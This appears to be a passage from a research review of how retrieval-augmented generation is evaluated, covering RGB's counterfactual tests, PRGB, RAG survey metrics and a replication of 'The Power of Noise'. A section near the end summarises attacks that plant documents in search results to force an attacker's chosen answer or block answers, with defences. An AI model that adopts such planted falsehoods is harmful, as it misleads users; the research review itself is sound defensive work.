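This test needed questions that the model could answer without documents, because otherwise it would have no way to detect a false statement. Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write such questions, checked the answers and searched for documents as before. They then manually replaced the correct answers in the documents with false ones. In one example, the documents state that New York hosted the 2004 Olympics.

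They restricted the test to models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly without documents. Most models failed this requirement, which is not surprising given that the questions came from ChatGPT's own knowledge. Only three combinations of model and language remained:

| Model and language | Correct without documents | Correct with false documents | Errors detected, exact wording | Errors detected, graded by ChatGPT | Detected errors corrected |
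|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89% | 9% | 8% | 7% | 57.14% |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91% | 17% | 1% | 3% | 33.33% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77% | 12% | 5% | 4% | 25.00% |

ChatGPT's accuracy in English fell from 89% to 9%. Since there were 100 questions, it lost at least 80 of the 89 answers it had got right without documents, an override rate of at least 90%. This is strong evidence that ChatGPT, in this set-up, followed false documents despite the warning and knowing the answers. But the evidence covers only two models, and only ChatGPT has English results.

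The correction rates are much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues don't say how many cases the rates are based on, but readers can infer the number from the table. If ChatGPT detected the error in 7 of 100 English questions, its 57.14% correction rate matches 4 of 7. Similarly, 33.33% matches 1 of 3 and 25% matches 1 of 4. The repository supports this reading, because the same script outputs both the graded detection rate and the correction rate. With 4 successes in 7 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The results therefore can't show that ChatGPT corrects errors better in English than in Chinese, or better than Qwen does.

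The result also seems to conflict with an experiment from the same year, in which Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to keep its own answer when a passage contained a swapped name. RGB's false documents were also made by swapping, yet ChatGPT adopted nearly all of them. Chen and colleagues edited real web pages by hand and supplied five documents at a time, which may have been more convincing than a single automatically altered passage. Their instruction may also have discouraged answering from memory, because it told the model to answer from the documents and to decline if they did not contain the answer. Nobody has run the two set-ups on the same questions with the same instruction, so the cause is still unknown.

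Chen and colleagues concede that RAG was not designed to correct errors in its sources, because developers add documents assuming that the model lacks the information. They defend the test because the internet contains a lot of fake news and the models had no safeguard against it. This is reasonable, but a high score is desirable only where the model's own knowledge is reliable.

### Later runs on RGB

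Researchers still use RGB, but seldom in its original form. In *HIRAG*, Jiao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to quote and cite the relevant passages before answering. These models did better on RGB than ordinary Llama models of similar size, but the researchers used only the noise and integration questions, leaving out those on refusals and false documents.

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, the refined English questions with five noise documents each. RGB uses this setup to test negative rejection, but Wang and colleagues measured accuracy instead of refusals. Claude's accuracy was more than 50 points lower with the documents than without them. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of how harmful bad retrieval can be. It may be, but the gap doesn't show how many of the lost answers became wrong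 answers and how many became refusals. A model that says the documents don't contain the answer also scores zero on accuracy, even though that is the right response under Chen and colleagues' rules.

Their own method prompts the model to write down relevant information from its training, compares this with the retrieved documents and selects the most reliable version. On the same questions, the method came close to the accuracy Claude achieved without documents.

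The most recent run is by Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with five documents per question and RGB's metrics. Most of the figures they give for GPT-3.5 under the standard set-up are identical to those from 2023, so they seem to have copied them. These are the results for the two models without any additional method:

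| Measure (English) | ChatGPT, 2023 paper | GPT-4o-mini, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Integration, no noise | 55% | 82% |
| Integration, 2 of 5 documents noise | 34% | 80% |
| Correct without documents (counterfactual questions) | 89% | 96% |
| Correct with false documents | 9% | 71% |
| Errors detected, graded | 7% | 77% |
| Detected errors corrected | 57.14% | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini also lost no accuracy as the noise ratio rose. The biggest change is in counterfactual robustness, where it kept most of its correct answers. If the model corrected all 77 errors it detected, at least 77 answers should have been correct, but the accuracy is 71%. Either the figures come from separate runs, or the grader accepted at least six answers that string matching rejected.

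Amamou and colleagues focused mainly on GraphRAG, which they tested with four prompts. In this method, a language model extracts entities and their relationships from the documents, then answers from the resulting graph. Without noise, GraphRAG raised GPT-3.5's integration score from 55% to between 82% and 87%. With false documents, however, it lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 71% to 35% at best, probably because the extraction turns a false sentence into a graph entry that looks like any other fact. Accuracy was 0% with a prompt that restricted the model to the documents, as one should expect if the model follows that instruction and the documents are false. This shows how much a counterfactual score depends on the prompt.

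Negative rejection improved least. The highest rejection rate for any combination of model, method and prompt was 42.66%, for GPT-4o-mini with the graph and the prompt restricting it to the documents. Amamou and colleagues conclude that current RAG systems are still poor at recognising unanswerable questions. This may be true, but RGB no longer provides good evidence for it, and later researchers built larger tests of whether systems decline to answer.

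### When models learn the news

A weakness of RGB is that the events in its questions are new only to models whose training data ends before they happened. The articles date from 2022 and 2023, and models released since then have usually learned about these events in training. The question files have also been on the public web since 2023, so some models may have been trained on the questions together with their answers.

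In the run by Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored over 50 points higher without documents than with them. Accuracy with documents can't be less than zero, so the model must have answered more than half of the refined English questions from parametric knowledge alone, less than a year after RGB appeared.

A model that already knows the answer can ignore the documents in the noise robustness and information integration tests, and it will seem to be good at finding information among noise. Amamou and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's steady accuracy partly to its stored knowledge. They don't report a no-retrieval baseline for the news questions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better reading. On negative rejection, stored knowledge lowers the score, so GPT-4o-mini, whose rejection rates are low, may have correctly answered many of the questions it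 didn't reject.

Counterfactual robustness is different because its questions were never meant to be new. Newer models know more of the answers, so more models could now pass the 70% requirement. This makes the improvement from 9% to 71% the most informative comparison between the two runs, although it is based on 100 questions.

One remedy would be to write new questions from the latest news every few months, but this would require continual work, and scores from different editions would not be comparable. Another remedy is to change the answers so that no model can know them.

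### PRGB: replacing the answers with placeholders

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) chose the second approach in *PRGB Benchmark*. The team is mostly at the Chinese company Ant Group and shares members with the HIRAG team. They objected that a correct answer in RGB might come from the model's memory. They also objected to RGB's instruction to decline when the documents lack the answer, because a model that is good at following instructions will decline more often, whether or not it is good at reading.

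PRGB (Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark) starts from facts about well-known subjects on Wikipedia, each in the form of a triplet, such as (2016 Olympics, host country, Brazil). The subjects form a hierarchy, with a "parent" such as the Olympics and "children" such as the Games of a particular year. There are 16,033 triplets in all. The researchers replaced the value in a triplet with a placeholder and had GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-MAX write a document around it. They then filled the placeholder with different values of the same type, so that the document might state that Canada hosted the 2016 Olympics. A model that answers "Brazil" from memory is wrong. In the main test, each question appears three times with different values, and the score is the average:

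$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(f(q_d, C_d(v_i)),\,a_d(v_i)\big)$$

Here D is the set of questions, n is the number of values tried per question (three), and C_d(v_i) is the set of documents for question q_d with the value v_i filled in. The model's output is f, a_d(v_i) is the answer that follows from v_i, and m is 1 if the output contains that answer and 0 otherwise.

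In one experiment, the Qwen2.5 models got some of the three versions right and others wrong for about 30% of questions, although only the inserted value had changed. A benchmark that asks each question once, as RGB does, would mark such a question simply right or wrong, depending on which version it used.

PRGB has 3,887 questions in English and 3,387 in Chinese, divided into three groups. One group, filtering, is similar to noise robustness but uses three kinds of noise. For a question about the host of the 2016 Olympics, weak noise would be a document about an unrelated subject, such as a film award, and moderate noise would be a document about the 2020 Olympics. Hard noise would be a general statement about the Olympics that may conflict with the facts of the 2016 Games. The main test uses up to four weak, four moderate and one hard noise document alongside one gold document, so the noise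 ratio is at most 0.9.

Combination is similar to information integration. Some questions ask for facts about two subjects, such as the host countries of two Olympics, and some ask for a complete list, such as the host cities of the 2018 World Cup. The hardest are general questions whose answers are spread over several specific documents. For example, when asked for the shape of eucalyptus leaves, GPT-4o gave the shape for one species and left out the other.

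In the reasoning group, the documents don't state the answer directly. The model might have to compare two values, or apply a rule for Ivy League libraries to Harvard. RGB has no equivalent group.

These are some of the English results in per cent. "With reasoning" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Model | Filtering | Combination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
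| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 94.89 | 85.32 | 76.09 | 84.89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.18 | 82.13 | 76.51 | 82.96 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 90.56 | 78.32 | 69.97 | 78.68 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 83.95 | 66.37 | 67.15 | 70.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.95 | 69.41 | 68.03 | 72.27 |
| GPT-4o | 81.62 | 65.69 | 64.83 | 70.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.90 | 56.76 | 61.00 | 63.16 |

The two rows for Qwen3-235B are the most useful comparison because they involve the same model and questions. Reasoning raised its score by 12 points on combination and by 7 on filtering. Every model in the table still scored lower on combining facts than on finding one, so this RGB finding also holds for questions that models couldn't answer from memory.

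The OpenAI models' scores should be read with some caution. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 60.79% overall and 35.37% on reasoning in their 2025 preprint, but 72.27% and 68.03% in the published version. GPT-4o's score also rose by ten points, while the other models' scores in the table stayed the same. The published paper doesn't explain the change. GPT-4o's new overall score of 70.89% is also inconsistent with its scores on the three groups of questions. Weighting those scores by the number of questions in each group gives 68.8%, whereas the same calculation reproduces Gemini's overall score exactly.

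In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues kept the number of noise documents at five and changed only their kind. On the Chinese filtering questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 95.33% when all five were weak noise and 80.83% when one was weak, three were moderate and one was hard. Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 95.58% to 92.92%. The losses were smaller in English, about 4 points for the 7B model and 2 for the 72B model. This is better evidence about noise than RGB's noise ratio, because the number of gold documents did not change. It also shows that a noise ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the noise resembles the right answer.

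Larger models were not always better at filtering. On English questions with weak noise, Qwen2.5-32B scored 82.68%, compared with 89.01% for the 7B model. Tan and colleagues explain that larger models tend to paraphrase and leave out details, while smaller ones copy the text. GPT-4 models, for example, often gave the month and year of an event but omitted the day. PRGB checks answers for required keywords, so it marks such replies as wrong. Some of the difference between models is therefore stylistic, though omitting the day is a real fault if the question asks for it.

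Replacing the answers can also make the documents absurd. In one example, the gold document dates a performance by Mozart to November 1786, while in a noise document Bobby McFerrin, an American singer born in 1950, performs the same piece in October 1783. GPT-4o gave the second date, which counts as an error, but a model that pointed out the absurdity would have received no credit for doing so. The researchers checked for inconsistencies by hand, but only in the roughly 30% of questions that several models had got wrong even without noise.

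Many of PRGB's gold documents would count as counterfactual documents in RGB. PRGB gives a model credit for accepting false statements that contradict its knowledge, whereas RGB gives credit for rejecting them. A model that accepted every document as true could score 100% on PRGB if it extracted the answers correctly. PRGB distinguishes answers taken from the documents from answers taken from memory more cleanly than RGB does, but it has no test of declining to answer and can't show whether a model would detect that a document is false.

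## December 2023 onward: the Gao et al. survey and its successors

Three months after Chen and colleagues posted RGB, Gao and colleagues at Tongji and Fudan universities in Shanghai posted a survey of RAG that presented RGB's four abilities alongside other ways of testing RAG systems. The survey, which they revised in 2024, draws on more than 100 studies and covers 26 tasks and nearly 50 datasets. Most of it is about how to build RAG systems, but one chapter deals with evaluation, which Gao and colleagues thought researchers had neglected in favour of new methods.

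Gao et al. divide RAG systems into three types. Naive RAG indexes the documents, searches once and generates an answer. Advanced RAG adds steps before the search, such as rewriting the question, and after it, such as reranking the results or cutting irrelevant text. In modular RAG, developers add, replace or rearrange components, so a system may search several times or let the model decide whether to search. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds agentic RAG, in which the model plans its own searches. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) still uses the three types from Gao et al. RGB tests only the last step of naive RAG, generating the answer. A modular system that received five noise documents could search again, but RGB cannot measure this.

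Tests of noisy documents were still a small part of the field. In the survey's table of datasets, most entries are ordinary collections of questions, and only one, NoMIRACL, appears under "robustness evaluation". It tests whether a model recognises when the retrieved passages lack the answer, and it covers many languages.

### What the evaluation chapter covers

Gao and colleagues begin with two targets, the quality of retrieval and the quality of generation. For retrieval they list standard measures from search engines. Suppose that a search for the 2021 Nobel winner returns the noise document about Ernaux first, the counterfactual document about Murakami second and the gold document about Gurnah third. Hit rate is the share of questions with at least one relevant document among the top k, so this search counts as a hit. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by the rank of the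 first relevant document, which here is 1/3. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write it as

$$\mathrm{nDCG@}k = \frac{1}{\mathrm{IDCG@}k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2^{rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where rel_i is the relevance grade of the document at rank i, and IDCG@k is the value of the sum for the best possible order. If the gold document has grade 1 and the others 0, the sum is 1/log₂4 = 0.5. The best order would give 1, so NDCG is 0.5.

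The Murakami page adds nothing to the score on any of the three measures, and neither would a page about football. A search that returns a falsehood therefore scores the same as one that returns harmless noise. If the graders judged relevance by topic, they may even have marked the Murakami page as relevant, which would raise the scores.

To evaluate generation, Gao and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy when a reference answer exists. When there is none, they recommend checking whether the generated answer is faithful to the documents, relevant to the question and harmless.

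They then introduce three "quality scores". Context relevance is high when the retrieved documents are to the point and contain little superfluous text. Faithfulness is high when the answer stays true to the documents. Answer relevance is high when the answer addresses the question. None of these requires the answer to be true. Beside them Gao and colleagues place the four abilities from RGB, and they assign all seven aspects to the two targets:

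| Target | Quality scores | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Context relevance | Noise robustness |
| Generation | Faithfulness, answer relevance | Negative rejection, information integration, counterfactual robustness |

### Differences between the survey and RGB

Gao and colleagues misclassify noise robustness as a measure of retrieval quality if the term means what it does in RGB. The documents in RGB are fixed, so a better retriever could not change any model's score. They also define noise robustness as the model's ability to manage noise documents, which is a property of the generator.

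The mistake carries over into their table of metrics, which lists precision as a measure of noise robustness. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and in RGB the tester sets this share. At a noise ratio of 0.8, precision is 0.2 regardless of the model, so it describes the test conditions and not the result. In a working system the retriever does determine how much noise the generator receives, but context relevance already covers that.

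For counterfactual robustness, the survey's table of frameworks lists accuracy as RGB's only metric and omits the error detection and correction rates. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model detected an error. A model that ignores the documents and answers from memory may be accurate without having noticed anything wrong, while a model that points out a false statement and then declines to answer gets no credit for accuracy.

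Gao and colleagues also describe the test as one of disregarding known inaccuracies "even when instructed about potential misinformation". In RGB the warning was meant to help the model, but "even" makes it sound like a further obstacle. A reader who knows the benchmark only from the survey would therefore probably underestimate how bad ChatGPT's result was.

The table of metrics has another problem, which is that it pairs aspects with measures that are poorly suited to them. For faithfulness, for example, it lists ROUGE-L, which Brown and colleagues define as

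$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the reference}}$$

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose a model receives the gold document, "On 7 October 2021 the Swedish Academy awarded the Nobel Prize in Literature to the novelist Abdulrazak Gurnah", and repeats it but replaces Gurnah's name with Haruki Murakami's. With the document as the reference, 16 of its 18 words match, so the score is 0.89, although the document doesn't support the one claim the user asked about.

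Gao and colleagues caution that these metrics are traditional measures taken from related work and are not yet a mature or standardised way to evaluate RAG. Their table also leaves out metrics designed specifically for RAG. It is therefore best read as a record of what researchers had used by early 2024.

### Grading without reference answers

A company that runs a help desk has no reference answers for most of its customers' questions. Gao and colleagues list three tools for this situation, RAGAS, ARES and TruLens, which all use language models to assign the three quality scores.

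RAGAS, which Es and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures faithfulness in two steps. A language model first breaks the answer into separate statements, then decides for each one whether it follows from the retrieved documents. The score is

$$F = \frac{|V|}{|S|}$$

where S is the set of statements in the answer and V is the set of those that the documents support, according to the model.

For answer relevance, a language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it could be answering. RAGAS then compares these with the real question:

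$$AR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{sim}(q,q_i)$$

Here q is the user's question, q_i is one of the generated questions, and sim is the cosine similarity of their vectors. For context relevance, a language model picks out the sentences in the documents that are needed to answer the question, and the score is their share of all the sentences. Only answer relevance uses cosine similarity, as the table by Gao and colleagues shows. Brown and colleagues mistakenly describe RAGAS as relying on it throughout.

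Now suppose that the retriever has returned only the counterfactual document from the Nobel example, and the model answers: "Haruki Murakami won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature. The Swedish Academy announced the award on 7 October 2021." The answer contains two statements and the document supports both, so faithfulness is 2/2 = 1. The reference answer "Abdulrazak Gurnah" is missing, so accuracy is 0. The other two quality scores would be high as well, because the answer addresses the question and the document consists of a single relevant sentence. Other replies to the same document would receive these scores:

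| Reply | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Haruki Murakami won it." | 1 | 0 |
| "Abdulrazak Gurnah won it." | 0 | 1 |
| "The documents do not allow me to answer." | 0/0, if the grader finds no factual claim | 0 |

A model that corrects a false document from its parametric knowledge, as RGB requires, therefore gets the lowest possible faithfulness score. The formula also has no sensible value for a refusal, so it can't measure negative rejection. And if the retriever had also returned the gold document, both names would probably count as faithful, because a document would support each.

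Faithfulness is still useful when measured alongside accuracy. If an answer is wrong but faithful, the documents are probably at fault, and the developer should check the corpus or the retriever. If it is wrong and unfaithful, the generator has added something that isn't in the documents. A developer without reference answers can measure only faithfulness, and may mistake a system that accurately repeats falsehoods for a reliable one.

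The score also depends on the grading model. A grader whose training data included the 2021 winner might reject the claim about Murakami even though the document supports it, which would wrongly lower the faithfulness score. Brown and colleagues warn that models used as graders have biases and are sensitive to the wording of their prompts, and recommend checking the grader against a small set of human judgements.

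ARES, also from 2023, makes such a check part of the method. Its developers train small language models as graders on questions and answers written by another model, including deliberately bad ones. People then label a few hundred real examples, which ARES uses to correct the graders' average error. For example, if a grader approved 80% of all the answers, but approved 85% of the labelled ones when people approved only 75% of those, ARES would subtract the ten-point difference and report 70%. It also gives a confidence interval, which few RAG benchmarks do. Brown and colleagues think that its need for extensive annotated data may limit its use, though a few hundred labels is not many for a company that already has users.

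TruLens is an open-source toolkit whose developers call context relevance, groundedness (another name for faithfulness) and answer relevance the "RAG triad". It uses a language model to look for support in the documents for each part of the answer, so like the other two tools, it would rate an answer that faithfully repeats a false document as grounded.

### RECALL and CRUD-RAG

Besides RGB, Gao and colleagues list two benchmarks, RECALL and CRUD-RAG. RECALL, from 2023, gives models contexts with false details and has them answer questions or write a text. For the writing task, it uses a reappearance rate, which measures how much of the false content the model repeats. If a tester changed the winner and the date in a report about the Nobel Prize, and the model repeated only the false winner, half of the false details would have reappeared.

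Unlike accuracy, the reappearance rate distinguishes a model that declines to answer from one that repeats the falsehood. But a low rate doesn't show that the model detected the falsehood, since a text that names no winner would also score low. As in RGB, word matching can also produce errors, here by counting "Murakami did not win" as a repetition.

CRUD-RAG is a Chinese benchmark built from news articles and named after the four basic database operations: create, read, update and delete. The corresponding tasks are continuing a text, answering questions, correcting errors and summarising. In the error-correction task, the model must use retrieved documents to correct mistakes in a text. For example, the text might name Murakami as the winner of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature, while the retrieved report names Gurnah.

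In CRUD-RAG's task, the errors are in the user's text and the documents are right, whereas in RGB's test of counterfactual robustness the errors are in the documents. Brown and colleagues compare the two because both involve detecting and correcting errors. But a model that always followed the documents would do well on CRUD-RAG's task and fail RGB's, so a good score on one is no evidence of ability on the other. Gao and colleagues blur the same distinction when they write that RGB, RECALL and CRUD-RAG all assess the "essential abilities" of RAG models. Their table lists different categories for CRUD-RAG, with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE-L that mostly compare the wording of two texts.

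### How later surveys classify robustness

*Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yu et al., 2024) classifies the measures by which two things each one compares. Faithfulness compares the answer with the documents, relevance compares it with the question, and correctness compares it with a reference answer. Retrieval measures compare the retrieved documents with either the question or the documents known to be relevant. In this scheme, the Murakami answer is faithful but incorrect because it agrees with the documents but not with the reference answer.

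Yu and colleagues list noise robustness, negative rejection and counterfactual robustness as additional requirements, alongside others such as speed, which avoids assigning noise robustness to the retriever. Separating these abilities makes sense because a tester can calculate faithfulness from one answer and one set of documents, but must run the same question at least twice, with different documents, to measure how noise affects a model.

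A year later, several of the same researchers published *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan et al., 2025), which extended the scope beyond answer quality to safety and computing cost. It also analysed how influential RAG papers had evaluated their systems.

Zhou and colleagues survey the trustworthiness of retrieval-augmented generation, which they divide into factuality, robustness, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. They first posted the survey in 2024, and the latest version covers work up to March 2026. It includes TRC Bench, a benchmark for all six dimensions, and their tests of 19 models on it. Their definition of robustness is broader than the noise test in RGB. It covers the share of useful information in the documents, and also how detailed the information is, what order it comes in and whether any of it is false.

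Zhou and colleagues classify RGB and RECALL as tests of the generator in their tables, which corrects the earlier survey. But they put both under factuality. Their robustness table contains only attacks and defences, so it omits RGB, the best-known benchmark of robustness to noise. It does include two of the 2023 experiments, with Pan and colleagues' false documents as an attack and Hong and colleagues' passage labeller as a defence. The boundary between factuality and robustness is unclear in any case, because Zhou and colleagues name noisy documents as a problem for both.

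That table also has at least one mistake. It lists a method by Shafran and colleagues as a defence, but the text correctly describes it as an attack that fills the search results with documents designed to block an answer.

Sharma's review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (June 2025) treats robustness as a design goal. Sharma sorts RAG systems by whether their main innovation is in the retriever, the generator or the way the two work together, then adds a fourth category for robustness and security. This category includes training on bad documents, restricting the generator so that it invents less, and resisting deliberate attacks. One method in it, RAAT, classifies retrieved passages as relevant, irrelevant or counterfactual, and trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever kind harms it most.

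Sharma recognises that systems can be designed to handle noise, not just tested for it afterwards. The first three categories in his scheme describe where a change is made, but the fourth describes its purpose, so the categories overlap. He lists RAG-Ex, which alters the retrieved text, under both generator-based and robust systems. Corrective RAG checks the quality of the documents before the model answers, which is surely a robustness measure, yet he places it with the systems that combine retriever and generator.

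### The metrics that studies use

These surveys describe what researchers could measure. In a systematic review of 128 highly cited studies, Brown and colleagues (August 2025) also examined what researchers measured in practice. They started with 4,721 records from five databases and removed duplicates. They then required at least 30 citations for papers from 2020 to 2024 and at least 15 for papers from 2025.

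Accuracy was by far the most frequent metric. Exact match and F1 were also very common, followed by word-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE-L. About a third of the studies reported human judgements of the answers. Two years after RAGAS and ARES appeared, only a handful of these most-cited studies used a language model as a grader.

Measures of robustness were rarer than the standard measures. Brown and colleagues cite three studies, including RGB, that report how often a system declines to answer, and two that measure "contextual bias", the tendency to adopt a wrong assumption from the documents when the model's own knowledge points to the right answer. The parametric override rate measures something similar. Brown and colleagues say such measures are rare because special datasets are costly to prepare and there are no agreed standards. The 128 studies used about 343 different datasets,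 so two studies may not be comparable even if both report accuracy.

The selection probably makes robustness look somewhat rarer than it was. New tests take time to collect citations, and Brown and colleagues left out some papers, including work on the robustness of search, because RAG was not their main subject. They also used a RAG system to help extract data from the papers. They acknowledge that it could invent information or miss a passage, and say they checked each entry against the original article. These problems might affect exact counts but are unlikely to explain why accuracy was so dominant.

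A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors come from bad retrieval. On MultiHop-RAG, a benchmark in their review whose questions require several documents, GPT-4 answered 56% correctly with documents from a real search and 89% when given the right documents. Bad retrieval therefore accounts for 33 of the 44 points GPT-4 lost, and it lost the other 11 even with the right documents.

Brown and colleagues recommend that every evaluation combine a measure of retrieval or word overlap, a measure of similarity in meaning, and a judgement by people or a language model. This would improve many studies, but a developer could follow all of the advice without ever changing a document. The scores would then show how the system performs on its current corpus, but not how it would perform if that corpus became noisier or somebody added a false page.

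### From noise to attacks

By 2026, attacks on RAG had become a research field of their own. In their August 2026 survey, Tran and colleagues sort these attacks by what the attacker wants: wrong answers, private information or unfair treatment of some group. They sort defences by whether they intervene during search, during reranking, during generation or after a bad answer has been generated. The last kind, which they call traceback, tries to identify the document responsible for the bad answer.

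The latest version of the survey by Zhou and colleagues sorts attacks and defences into four classes each, although Tran and colleagues state in their own survey that Zhou and colleagues classify neither. The main difference is that Tran and colleagues give more detail, specifying for each component what an attacker would need to know and be able to do, for example whether the attacker can only add documents to the corpus or can also inspect the retriever's internal parameters. This helps in judging test results, because an attack that works only with full access to the retriever is weak evidence of the risk from a stranger who edits a public web page.

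Their table of robustness benchmarks is almost completely different from the one by Gao and colleagues. Of its five entries, three test planted documents, one tests small changes to the question, and one tests conflicts between the documents and the model's own knowledge. The table omits RGB and includes no test of whether a model declines to answer when the documents are merely useless. Ordinary noise is surely more common than sabotage, so a developer who relied on this table alone would prepare mainly for the less common problem.

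Four of the five benchmarks report an attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. If the rate is 10%, the other 90% of answers could be correct answers, refusals, or different wrong answers. Two of the benchmarks give no other measure of the answers. The attack success rate needs to be read together with accuracy, because an attacker who only wanted to make the system useless could succeed completely while the rate stayed at zero.

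Tran and colleagues also discuss URAG, a 2026 benchmark that measures uncertainty as well as accuracy. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers large enough to include the right one with a chosen probability. A large set means the system is uncertain. More accurate systems normally produce smaller sets, but URAG's developers found that noisy retrieved documents can disrupt this relationship, leading a system to give a wrong answer with high confidence. Measuring accuracy and faithfulness would not reveal this problem, which matters to anyone using a model's confidence to decide when it should decline to answer.

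## 2024 to 2026: irrelevant documents and declining to answer

RGB treated documents without the answer as making the model's task harder. Four months later, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, reported that adding random documents to a prompt could raise accuracy by up to 35%, and the survey by Gao and colleagues repeated this as a gain of over 30%. Later work traced most of the gain to an unusual prompt, under which models often cut their answers short or declined to answer even when they had the right document. The reported gain therefore does not by itself show that developers should pad their prompts with unrelated text.

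### Random documents as padding

Cuconasu and colleagues used Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, and a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They tested four small models: Llama 2, Falcon and MPT, with 7 billion parameters each, and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion. They compressed the models' parameters to 4 bits each to save memory. The prompt told the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to output a fixed code if no document contained one. They capped replies at 15 tokens.

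In the first experiment, each prompt contained the gold document and a varying number of others. Some were on-topic noise, meaning the highest-ranked search results that lacked the answer. Others came from random places in Wikipedia. These are the accuracies in per cent on 10,000 questions, with the gold document placed last, next to the question:

| Documents added | Llama 2, on-topic | Llama 2, random | MPT, on-topic | MPT, random |
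|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.42 | 56.42 | 21.48 | 21.48 |
| 1 | 42.83 | 48.62 | 17.91 | 21.25 |
| 4 | 37.95 | 52.21 | 20.59 | 29.30 |
| 8 | 37.48 | 56.09 | 19.44 | 29.11 |
| 14 | 41.18 | 58.59 | – | – |

Four random documents raised MPT's accuracy by 8 points, a relative gain of 36%. No other model gained nearly as much. Llama 2 lost 8 points with one random document and needed a dozen to gain about 2. Phi-2 gained less than 2 points at best, and Falcon's accuracy only fell. The effect also depended on the gold document's position. When it came first, far from the question, 18 random documents lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to 35%.

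The 35% figure comes from a second experiment, in which the prompt contained ordinary search results that might not include a gold document. With the top four results from a retriever that compares vectors, Llama 2 answered 18.66% of the questions correctly. With 15 random passages placed before those results, it answered 25.30% correctly. The gain was less than 7 percentage points, but it looks large as a relative increase because the starting score was low.

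That starting score is oddly low. The top four results contained the answer to 47.84% of the questions, so Llama 2 failed on most of the questions whose answers it had been given. Padding the prompt with Reddit posts or strings of random words helped even more than padding it with Wikipedia passages, so the information in the added text can't explain the improvement. Cuconasu and colleagues hypothesize that in a short prompt the model's attention may concentrate on too few words, which makes its output degenerate, and that extra text spreads the attention out.

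### What happened when the prompt changed

In *The Powerless Noise* (2026), Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments. Under the original conditions, their results for Llama 2 were nearly the same as the original ones. MPT also gained from random documents, but their tables report two different scores for it with the gold document alone, 21.65% and 18.13%. Its best relative gain could therefore be 24% or 48%, depending on which score is used.

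Mazuryk and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. They reported that running the models without 4-bit compression made little difference, though Llama 2's gain without compression was only about 0.1 points in their main comparison. Next they gave the original prompt to four newer models. Mistral, Falcon3 and Qwen2.5 did best with the gold document alone. Llama 3 had the largest apparent gain, from 14.62% to 68.72% with 12 random documents, but its starting score was low because in 73.6% of its outputs it had written a row of blanks and a piece of the instruction instead of an answer.

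The prompt's code for "no answer" caused a similar problem. Mazuryk and colleagues put the prompt in the chat format these models expect and allowed replies of 100 tokens. Random documents still raised Llama 2's score from 54.67% to 68.93%. But when the model had only the gold document, 51.7% of its wrong outputs contained the "no answer" code. The random documents seem to have helped mainly by making such outputs less common.

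Finally, they removed the refusal code and the five-token limit from the instruction. These are the accuracies with the gold document alone and with 14 random documents added:

| Model | Original prompt, gold only | Original prompt, 14 random added | New prompt, gold only | New prompt, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.91 | 61.03 | 81.31 | 78.93 |
| Llama 3 | 14.62 | 67.93 | 87.03 | 85.08 |
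| Mistral | 75.86 | 72.37 | 85.66 | 84.36 |
| Falcon3 | 71.26 | 68.62 | 85.73 | 83.16 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.55 | 52.27 | 87.06 | 86.83 |

With the new prompt, every model scored far higher, and adding random documents lowered scores slightly. The gain from random documents therefore did not appear in these newer models under ordinary conditions. The closest to an exception was Qwen2.5, which gained 2 points with a different prompt that asked for a short answer and let the model say it was unsure.

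Given only the gold document, the five models scored 3 to 11 points lower with that other prompt, which invites them to decline, than with the prompt in the table. The two prompts also differ in other ways, but Mazuryk and colleagues think the scores were probably lower because the option to decline makes models overcautious.

The re-test used only models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 8 billion parameters. Mazuryk and colleagues also tried the new prompts only with a guaranteed gold document. The 35% gain came from ordinary search results, a setup they repeated only with the original prompt. That gain is unlikely to survive a better prompt, but dropping the refusal option is a bigger change when half the questions have no answer in the documents.

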